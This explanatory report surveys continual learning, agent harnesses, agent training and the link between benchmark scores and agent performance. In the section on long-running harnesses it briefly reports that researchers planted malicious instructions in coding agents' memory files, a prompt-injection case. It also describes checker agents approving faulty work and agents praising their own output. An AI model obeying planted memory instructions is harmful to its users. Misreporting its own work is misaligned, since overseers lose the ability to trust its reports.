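A model with two weights shows how learning a new fact can make a model forget an old one. Its answer to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It has learned that the answer to $(1, 1)$ is 2, using the weights $(1, 1)$. Training it only on the new fact that the answer to $(1, 0)$ is 3 raises $w_1$ to 3. It leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ is 0 and so $w_2$ has no effect on the error. The model now gets the new answer right, but its answer to $(1, 1)$ has changed from 2 to 4.

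The weights $(3, -1)$ would give both correct answers, so the model could store both facts. Training didn't find those weights because the new example didn't penalise forgetting the old fact. The forgetting here comes from the training method, and mixing old examples with new ones fixes it. Developers of large models do this too, but it takes a lot of computation when the old material is most of the internet.

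Developers can also freeze a model's original weights and train a small set of new ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. It is cheap enough that they can produce a separate version for each customer. According to Transformer, it works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

### Networks that change as they read

The difference between a state and a set of weights is smaller than it first appears. Leaving out its gradual decay, DeltaNet's update of its state matrix $S$ can be written as

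$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t k_t\,(k_t^\top S_{t-1} - v_t^\top)$$

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the new value $v_t$ and what the network has stored under the key $k_t$. The network corrects this difference as it reads, which is a small step of training.

Titans, which Google researchers first published in December 2024, replaces the matrix with a small neural network that serves as memory. The memory predicts the value for each key, and a large error, which the researchers call surprise, changes its weights a lot. A second mechanism lets old contents fade. The main model stays frozen, as Transformer notes. Google tested Titans with up to 760 million weights and reported that it could find single facts in texts of more than two million tokens.

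Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a range of speeds. Some parts of the network change with almost every token and others only rarely, so that new information can be stored gradually without overwriting everything else. A network built on this principle, called Hope, was tested with up to 1.3 billion weights and did somewhat better than a transformer of the same size at predicting text and answering common-sense questions.

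End-to-end test-time training, published in December 2025 by a group including researchers from Stanford and Nvidia, keeps a fairly ordinary transformer but lets it attend only to recent text. As older text moves outside that range, the model trains some of its own weights to predict it, which compresses the text into those weights. "End-to-end" means that the original training prepares the weights for these later updates. A model with three billion weights used 128,000 tokens of context as well as a transformer with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, as an agent must when it looks up a bank account number.

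These experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones and mostly measured how well a network handles one long text. In Titans and test-time training, the weights return to their original values after each text. An agent built this way would lose what it learned in one task before starting the next unless someone saved the changed weights, and repeated saving brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

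### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and expected it to last for years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed later that year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The publication Transformer, which reports these positions, also quotes two writers who doubt that continual learning matters so much. Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would transform the world even without it.

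Patel restated his case in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies train models on many tasks that a computer can check, in environments that can be reset thousands of times. He argues that many valuable skills can't be practised this way. Nobody can restart a court case or a new business a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference. A model would have to learn these skills from a few real attempts, and most of the useful experience comes after release, when nothing the model does changes its weights.

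Patel also sets out the opposing view, that if employees need six months to become productive, a large enough context window could hold those six months. This is difficult for now, because an agent that reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day would accumulate about 60 million in six months, while Transformer puts the largest windows at one to two million. Patel's deeper objection is that storing everything isn't the same as learning from it. He thinks people can apply their experience to new situations because they compress it.

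The Continual-ARC experiment from the section on memory supports Patel's distinction, because changing the weights helped with new puzzles and notes did not. However, the puzzles were abstract and most of the models were small. The supplier firm probably doesn't need an agent that learns by changing its weights, because the agent only needs to remember facts and procedures for three days.

By late November 2026, the evidence was against the strong form of Douglas's forecast. Anthropic's own memory experiments that month improved Claude's performance without changing its weights. If good notes count as continual learning, one could call the forecast partly right, since the latest models clearly gain from experience on tasks that resemble earlier ones. "Satisfying" is too vague a standard to settle whether the forecast was right.

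### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks neither more layers nor changing weights would be enough. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system made of separate modules. One perceives the current state, another predicts what possible actions would lead to, a third scores how undesirable each predicted result is, and a fourth searches for the actions with the lowest score. A short-term memory holds the states, and another module adjusts the others to the task.

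The prediction module is the main departure from language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, including details that nobody could foresee. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, first converts what it observes into a more abstract representation and makes its predictions there. If $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $x$ the present and $y$ what follows action $a$, training reduces

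$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a moving car. It could also reduce the error to zero by giving every input the same representation, so the training method has to prevent this.

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, it chose movements whose predicted result came closest to that picture. In places it had not seen during training, it succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This shows the approach can produce a world model good enough for planning, though only for short tasks with a robot arm.

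In 2026, LeCun still maintained that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Evidence about office agents can't refute that claim, but it can be used to test one of his supporting arguments. He has argued that because language models produce one token after another, small errors accumulate and the chance of a correct result falls exponentially with length. This is the compounding model from the section on longer tasks. It holds only if agents can't repair their errors, but they can check their work and try again. Since 2024, agents have gone from failing most short desktop tasks to completing most of them, and the best models now rival classical planners.

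His case is stronger for physical work, because language models did badly at laundry and dishes in the humanoid robot test. That doesn't show that a JEPA system would do better, since V-JEPA 2 moved single objects with a different robot. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same robot, dishes and amount of practice.

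## Supplying a missing capability through the harness or through training

Developers may be able to supply an ability that an agent lacks by changing the harness around the model or, if they have access to the weights, by training the model further. Both options are open to a small firm that can't redesign the transformer. The clearest evidence of what a harness can do comes from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

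### One model, two harnesses

The games make up a benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and later levels combine rules the player had to discover in earlier ones. The foundation ranks models on 55 unpublished games, which are harder than its 25 public ones.

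If people typically need $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and an unfinished level counts as zero. When the foundation says people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

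When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the history grows long. In the supplier task, an agent under the Standard harness could see on Tuesday that it had skipped Harlow Printing, but it would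 know why only if it had written the reason in a visible reply.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | \$49,791 | 96.7% | \$23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | \$38,166 | 98.0% | \$21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | \$48,090 | 98.4% | \$19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | \$40,705 | 99.9% | \$18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | \$37,317 | 98.4% | \$18,147 |
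| Maximum | 62.7% | \$26,098 | 98.6% | \$17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The weights are the same throughout, so the harness must account for the gap. More reasoning helped a lot under the Standard harness and hardly at all under the adapter, probably because an agent that loses its conclusions has to work out the game again before each move.

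The gap also seems to come mostly from unfinished games rather than wasted moves. ARC Prize counts 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, out of what would be 480 if all 80 games were run at all six settings. The adapter solved nearly everything, so the Standard harness probably left well over half of the 480 unfinished.

The adapter switches on both retained reasoning and compaction, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports what each does alone, so the results don't show that Astra lacked only memory. The retained reasoning also includes plans and guesses about the rules, which help with planning and prediction. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so they have rarely met the Standard harness's conditions in training. If the "none" setting really switches off private reasoning, there was little reasoning to retain in that row,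 yet the gap is still more than 60 points. A tester could separate these effects by switching on retained reasoning and compaction one at a time.

The model matters at least as much as the harness. With both settings on, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote a sixth as many tokens. Astra scored much higher than that on the harder games without either setting, possibly because it writes better notes. It invented a compact shorthand for the position of objects, the rules and the next steps, so it kept more of what it had worked out from one turn to the next.

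Press reports often compared scores from different test conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder unpublished ones.

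A harness can also contain part of the solution. Before launch, researchers who had seen three of the public games built harnesses for them, and the foundation then tried those harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without that harness. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. A harness made for its own task is fine for the supplier firm, as long as the firm doesn't expect the same success when it changes accounting systems again.

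### What harnesses for long work add

The simplest way to help an agent with long tasks is to have it keep notes like those described in the section on memory. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes agents that keep separate files for their plan, their progress and the rules they have learned, so that each session can start with an empty context window. Attackers can also exploit such files. Shivam, in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, reports that researchers planted malicious instructions in the memory files of two coding agents and influenced their later sessions.

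Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, because the same session continued with a shortened history, but starting a new session from written handover files did. The handover has to contain everything the next session needs, and omissions are hard to repair later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore describes a complete log of events kept outside the context window. The agent can look up old events in the log, and a new copy of the harness can continue from it after a crash.

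A harness can also give part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate run of the model with its own context window. The main agent might pass it two supplier records and the rules for recognising duplicates, and get back a one-line answer. The sub-agent's screenshots and false starts stay out of the main agent's window. But the sub-agent won't have what the bookkeeper said about Harlow unless the main agent includes it.

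Checking is a good use for a separate agent, because agents tend to praise their own work. An Anthropic engineer built a harness with a planner, a builder and a checker that tested the finished program in a web browser. At first, the checker found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. It became useful only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program for making video games. Working alone, the model produced a program in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, it produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covered one program per set-up, and the person who built the harness judged both, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is. Microsoft measured a much smaller gain from a different component, which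 turns records of successful work into written procedures. According to Shivam, this component improved results on two agent benchmarks by about 5%.

Stronger models can make these parts of the harness unnecessary. When Anthropic moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and the fresh starts only added cost and delay. The games program had needed ten stages, each with its own checks, but Opus 4.6 later worked on a music program for more than two hours without such stages. The whole job took about four hours and \$124. The planner was still worth keeping, because the model attempted a less ambitious program without one. The checker had become a waste of money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still found that the music program's record button recorded nothing.

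An outdated component can also do harm. Anthropic ran each agent in a single isolated workspace because earlier models couldn't manage several. Later models no longer needed this limit, and it meant that if the workspace failed, the agent lost its state for everything it was working on. When an engineer tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once, the results got worse and nobody could tell why. Removing one part at a time showed which ones still helped.

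### Three ways to train an agent

The most direct way to train an agent is to have it imitate recordings of successful work. Training raises the probability of each recorded action $a_t$, given everything the agent had seen up to that point, $s_t$, by reducing

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the action. This works even if the model has never completed the task. Its weakness is that good recordings contain few mistakes. An experienced bookkeeper rarely saves the same supplier twice, so a model that only imitates her gets little practice at cleaning up duplicates.

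Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own mistakes. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would get at least one success in eight attempts on fewer than 8% of tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Their model's success rate in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, stayed near zero even after long reinforcement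 learning, so they had to train it on recordings first.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains an agent on its own attempts without needing rewards. The agent starts from situations in expert recordings, tries its own actions and learns to predict what happens next. It also learns by reflecting on its choices. If it merges two suppliers in a test copy and their invoices disappear, it can learn from that result even if nobody has written a program to score the attempt. The method resembles the prediction training covered in the section on world models, but it can prepare an agent for reinforcement learning rather than form part of it.

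### Whether training carries over

A firm that pays for training needs to know whether the benefit will last if its software changes. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were online shopping (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). The table shows the changes in percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

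| Trained on | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four | Largest change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | WebShop, −18.3 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environments it had trained in and 3.4 in the others. Training in BabyAI lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, so the model may have learned to rely on the list, though the experiment didn't test this.

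Training carried over much better within the same environment. Training the same model on only the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues also found that models trained in several environments in sequence kept most of what they had learned earlier, and that mixing the environments gave the best overall balance.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got worse results with Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from two versions of the model, they trained it in one of four environments and tested it in the others. Performance fell in 16 of the 18 tests and rose slightly in the other two. Training in ALFWorld cut one version's success at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. That version had learned to shop shortly before, from only 20 steps of reinforcement learning, so some of the drop may be the loss of a barely formed skill.

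In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on recordings beforehand reduced the later decline in a skill the recordings covered but led to a decline in one they left out. When the recordings included household tasks, later practice in shopping lowered household success by 22%, compared with 58% without the recordings. Success at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle absent from the recordings, fell by 36%, whereas it rose slightly without them.

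During training, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in about half of its attempts. Based on their reported success rates, this raised overall success by 6% to 33% in environments where the agent had not trained, depending on the starting model and the training environment. For three of the six comparisons, the paper reports larger gains than its own success rates support. Success usually stayed below its level before training, so the extra details did more to limit the damage from training than to add new skill. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other abilities.

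The choice of training environment also matters. The model did better at SciWorld after training in Sokoban than after training in the more realistic ALFWorld, even though Sokoban looks nothing like a laboratory. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments are better for training when they require the agent to process a lot of information and plan far ahead. They treat this conclusion as tentative because they had only four environments.

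All these models are small, and the leading companies train theirs in far more environments. Astra's success at games it had never seen could mean that such broad training carries over well, but outsiders can't rule out that it practised on similar games. The foundation has already seen signs of such practice with its older puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for their colours without being given it.

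### Practice that can be repeated

Patel's point about skills that can't be practised thousands of times also applies to some work on a computer. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that models need so many attempts because they learn so slowly from each one. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried to go through the same checkout. He gives this as one reason why computer use had improved more slowly than coding and mathematics, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. Others include a shortage of good training data with images.

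His explanation implies that computer use should improve quickly once developers can copy websites and office software cheaply. The OSWorld scores in the section on grounding fit this prediction. The best full completion rate on OSWorld 2.0's long tasks more than doubled between June 2026, when he was writing, and late November. By June, agents could already complete most of the short tasks in the original OSWorld, so "slow" fairly described only the longer work.

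But practice on copies may not have caused the rise. Better vision and better harnesses would produce the same trend, and the companies don't publish enough about their training to show which was responsible. METR's finding that models still do badly where success depends on judgement also fits Patel's view, but such tasks are both hard to score and hard to repeat, so they can't show which of the two holds models back. A better test would compare tasks that a program can score equally well but that differ in how easily an agent can restart them.

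Developers may also be able to make more kinds of work repeatable. Patel expects AI agents to build the copies themselves as they get better at coding. According to Shivam, Google's Dream-RSI turns records of an agent's past searches for solutions into a simulator for trying new search strategies without running the agent again. Google reports that this required up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than an existing system. But a record contains only the results of choices that somebody made. The log of one migration can't show what would have happened if the agent had merged the Harlow records before approving them. To find out, the supplier firm needs a working copy of the accounts.

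### Choosing a remedy for the supplier task

If the earlier tests found a weakness, such as the agent losing track of which suppliers it has finished with, the firm should try the remedies one at a time, starting with those it can test and undo most quickly.

1. It checks the harness settings. If the harness discards the agent's reasoning or cuts off old messages, the firm switches on retained reasoning and compaction and repeats the test.
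2. It adds one component that addresses the weakness, such as a progress file or a separate checker, and keeps it only if the results improve enough to justify the cost.
3. It tries a newer model in the same harness, then removes the added components one at a time to see which are still needed.
4. It considers training only if the same weakness appears in many tasks and changes to the harness don't fix it.
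5. It suspects the architecture only if neither a better harness nor training helps as the task gets longer.

Whether a component is worth its cost depends on the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a checker lowers the share of batches with a serious error from 20% to 5%, and each such error costs \$200 to repair. The checker then saves \$30 per batch on average, so it is worth using if it costs less than that to run.

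Training rarely makes sense for a single three-day migration. In a made-up example, 200 practice tasks with eight attempts each, repeated ten times, require 16,000 attempts. Before that, someone has to build a resettable copy of the system and a program that scores the results. A company that moves hundreds of firms to the same accounting system could spread this work over many migrations. Given the results on transfer, it should vary the layouts and rules during practice and keep at least one accounting system out of training for the final test. It should also retest the trained model on its other work.

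| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change harness settings | Little, and it may save money, as it did with Astra | Hours | The setting works only with one company's models |
| Add harness components | From a few files to 20 times the cost of a plain run | Days | The component fits one system or becomes outdated |
| Train the model | A resettable copy, a scoring program and thousands of attempts | Weeks or months | The agent improves at what it practised and gets worse at other work |
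| Change the architecture | A different model, which the firm can't build itself | Whenever a supplier offers one | The new design is worse at something else, such as recalling exact details |

The tester compares short and long runs to decide whether to suspect the architecture. If the agent gets 98% of ten-supplier batches right, and errors only compound, it should get through 160 suppliers without an error about 72% of the time ($0.98^{16}$). If it succeeds only 20% of the time, its accuracy per batch is falling in longer runs. The tester can restart the agent with a fresh context window and a progress file after every ten suppliers. If success then rises to about 72%, the growing context was the problem, and the firm can keep the restarts whatever the underlying cause. If neither restarts nor practice on long runs helps, the tester should check whether the longer lists are harder in themselves,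 for example because they contain more duplicates far apart, before suspecting the architecture.

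## Using chat and exam scores to predict agent performance

A better model may cost the firm less than any of these remedies. Developers publish each new model's scores on tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and looking them up is free, whereas a realistic test of the supplier task takes days to build. The firm therefore needs to know how well a model's score on questions predicts its success at tasks. (This concerns ability only, since refusals and misconduct need tests of their own.)

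### Many benchmarks, few factors

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields.

Principal component analysis shows how much of this pattern a single number can capture. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescaled so that every column has the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. The next component does the same for the variation that remains. If $k$ benchmarks all have correlation $r$ with each other, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

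$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With ten benchmarks and $r = 0.7$, the share is 73%. Factor analysis, a related method, models only the variation that the benchmarks have in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors with another that found only one, and argues that such studies need a wider range of tests.

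General ability plausibly carries over to agent tasks. *PACE* (2026) points out that fixing software bugs requires planning, writing code and checking it, and that cheaper tests in which the model takes no actions measure all of these skills.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested whether such scores predict agents' results. Across 77 models and eight benchmarks, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They correspond roughly to general ability, reasoning and programming. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's values on the three components, the prediction is

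$$\text{agent score} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s from weaker models, then used them to predict how the strongest models would perform. The predictions were close for GPT-4 on two collections of agent tasks and for Claude 2 on one. Programming scores had a large influence on the predictions for both collections. But three predictions about two models are little evidence, and both models date from 2023 and ran in simple harnesses.

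### Forecasts for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of models that did not yet exist. They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the benchmark score. That measure was either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chat replies.

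To check the methods, Pimpale and colleagues fitted them to older models and used them to predict the scores of the best newer ones. Predicting the first component from release date, and then the score from that component, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo instead of the component gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the score directly from release date gave 12.5. These checks used only question benchmarks, so they don't show how large the errors would be for agents. The researchers chose Elo for the agent forecasts because most leading models had a rating.

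In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and that agents in a simple harness would solve 54%. On Cybench, a test of computer security, the forecasts were 66% and 55%, respectively. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, the forecast was a score of 0.73, where 1 matches a human expert.

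The SWE-bench forecast for the best agents was fairly close, but the forecast for agents with a simple harness was far too low. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a harness that could only run commands and edit files. In November, it reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out gains from longer reasoning, and this omission may explain the low forecast.

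The six-point miss at the top of the scale is hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A difference of a few points there is therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill.

### What a correlation of 0.9 can and cannot do

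Suppose that question scores and agent success have a correlation of 0.9 across models, which is higher than most of the figures above. The typical error of a prediction, measured in standard deviations of agent success, is then

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$$

If success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a typical error is almost nine points. Comparing two models involves two such errors. The table shows how often the model with the higher question score is also the better agent, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

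| Gap in question scores, in standard deviations | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 86% |
| 1 | 93% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 54% |

Question scores can thus separate strong models from weak ones, but between close rivals they are not much better than a coin toss. A buyer usually compares close rivals. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If the correlation is 0.9 over all models, and the current ones vary only a third as much in their question scores, the correlation among the current ones is

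$$\frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{0.19 + 0.81 \times \tfrac{1}{9}}} \approx 0.57$$

Direct comparisons give correlations of about this size or lower. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.67 with the ranking on MMMU-Pro, a general test of reasoning about images, at 0.59 with the ranking on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and at 0.44 with the ranking on questions about charts. Some of the disagreement is noise, since the comparison used only 150 questions from GPQA-Diamond. If a model answers 85% of them correctly, its score has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

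Questions that resemble the task can predict agent performance much better. Scores on the spatial planning part of *AgentVQA* had a correlation of 0.895 with scores on an interactive test of physical tasks, though with 12 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.97. Sharing a topic with the task isn't always enough. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on questions about long documents with their performance as agents, which also requires using long contexts. The correlation was weak overall and almost absent for coding and tool use.

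### When developers train a model differently

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a general factor doesn't explain. The first component, the general factor, accounted for about half the variance across its benchmarks. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to agentic tests, such as office work and operating a desktop, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look simpler than they are.

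*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a general factor with exceptions. All 15 correlations among six benchmarks were positive, but the correlation between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of the correlations may rest on as few as five models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Past scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI considers Claude's scores slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

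If the abilities are separate, a correlation across past models can break when a developer changes what it trains for. Let a model's question score be $Q = g + q$ and its agent success be $A = g + a$, where $g$ is what the two have in common, and $q$ and $a$ come from separate training. If $g$ has a variance of 0.9, and $q$ and $a$ each have a variance of 0.1, the correlation between $Q$ and $A$ is 0.9. Suppose a developer then trains a new model on exam questions until $Q$ rises by one standard deviation, while $A$ stays the same. Predictions based on the old relationship would overestimate the agent's success by 0.9 standard deviations, about twice the typical error. They would underestimate a model trained mainly to act, and a firm that relied on exam scores might reject it.

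*APTBench* (2025) gives some evidence that later training matters. It compared models' scores on general tests right after pretraining with the agentic results of their finished versions, and the general scores predicted those results poorly. General tests also separated the models less clearly than agentic tests did, which would weaken the correlation even if later training had no effect.

An agent's performance also depends on its environment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) measured models' knowledge and reasoning separately and used them to explain how well scientific agents performed. Differences between models accounted for 31% to 46% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the environments and tasks. Question scores also can't show how much a change of harness will help.

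### Naming the right choice and taking another

Even a question that closely matches the task measures only what the model recommends. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares recommendations with actions in a simple game. On each of 50 turns, the model presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs, and it tries to earn as much as possible overall. A well-known rule is to press the button with the highest score, where the score is the button's average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often.

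The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. An exam question about which button to press would not have revealed this problem.

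The model failed largely because it tended not to try new buttons. When the researchers made it try every button first, it did almost as well as the rule. Reinforcement learning also made smaller Gemma models explore more. Being bad at choosing at random can't explain this failure, because the rule requires no random choices, though *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes it as one reason models fail to act on what they know.

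Gemma 2 is a fairly small model from 2024, but newer models have a similar weakness on a harder task. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, affected the costs, and the agent saw only their symptoms. Each week it had to write down what it thought was happening before it could place an order. Its total cost $C$ gave a skill score:

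$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}}$$

$C_{\text{simple}}$ is the cost of a fixed ordering rule that ignores all symptoms. $C_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the cost of a program that receives the same information as the agent and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and the two models that scored below zero identified problems slightly faster than the others. Some agents ordered too little after a correct diagnosis, while others spent more on protection than the threatened stock was worth. Air freight cost \$15 a unit and sea freight \$4, so an agent could lose a lot of money by reacting to every warning.

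The models may have failed to place the right order because they didn't know what it was. The Bayesian program had the exact probabilities of how long each problem would last, while the models had only a description in words. A model could correctly name a congested port and still misjudge when the congestion would clear. An exam that tested only diagnosis would have given the four models nearly equal scores.

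In other fields, the gap can be much smaller. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not choose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, partly because it committed more readily to an action, often the wrong one.

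### The same average with different reliability

Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time (see the section on longer tasks). Suppose two agents both average 80% on 100 tasks, but one always solves the same 80, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run. If each task is run five times, the first agent solves 80 tasks in all five runs, and the second solves only about 33 ($100 \times 0.8^5$). A firm can give the first agent the work it is known to handle, but has to check everything the second one does.

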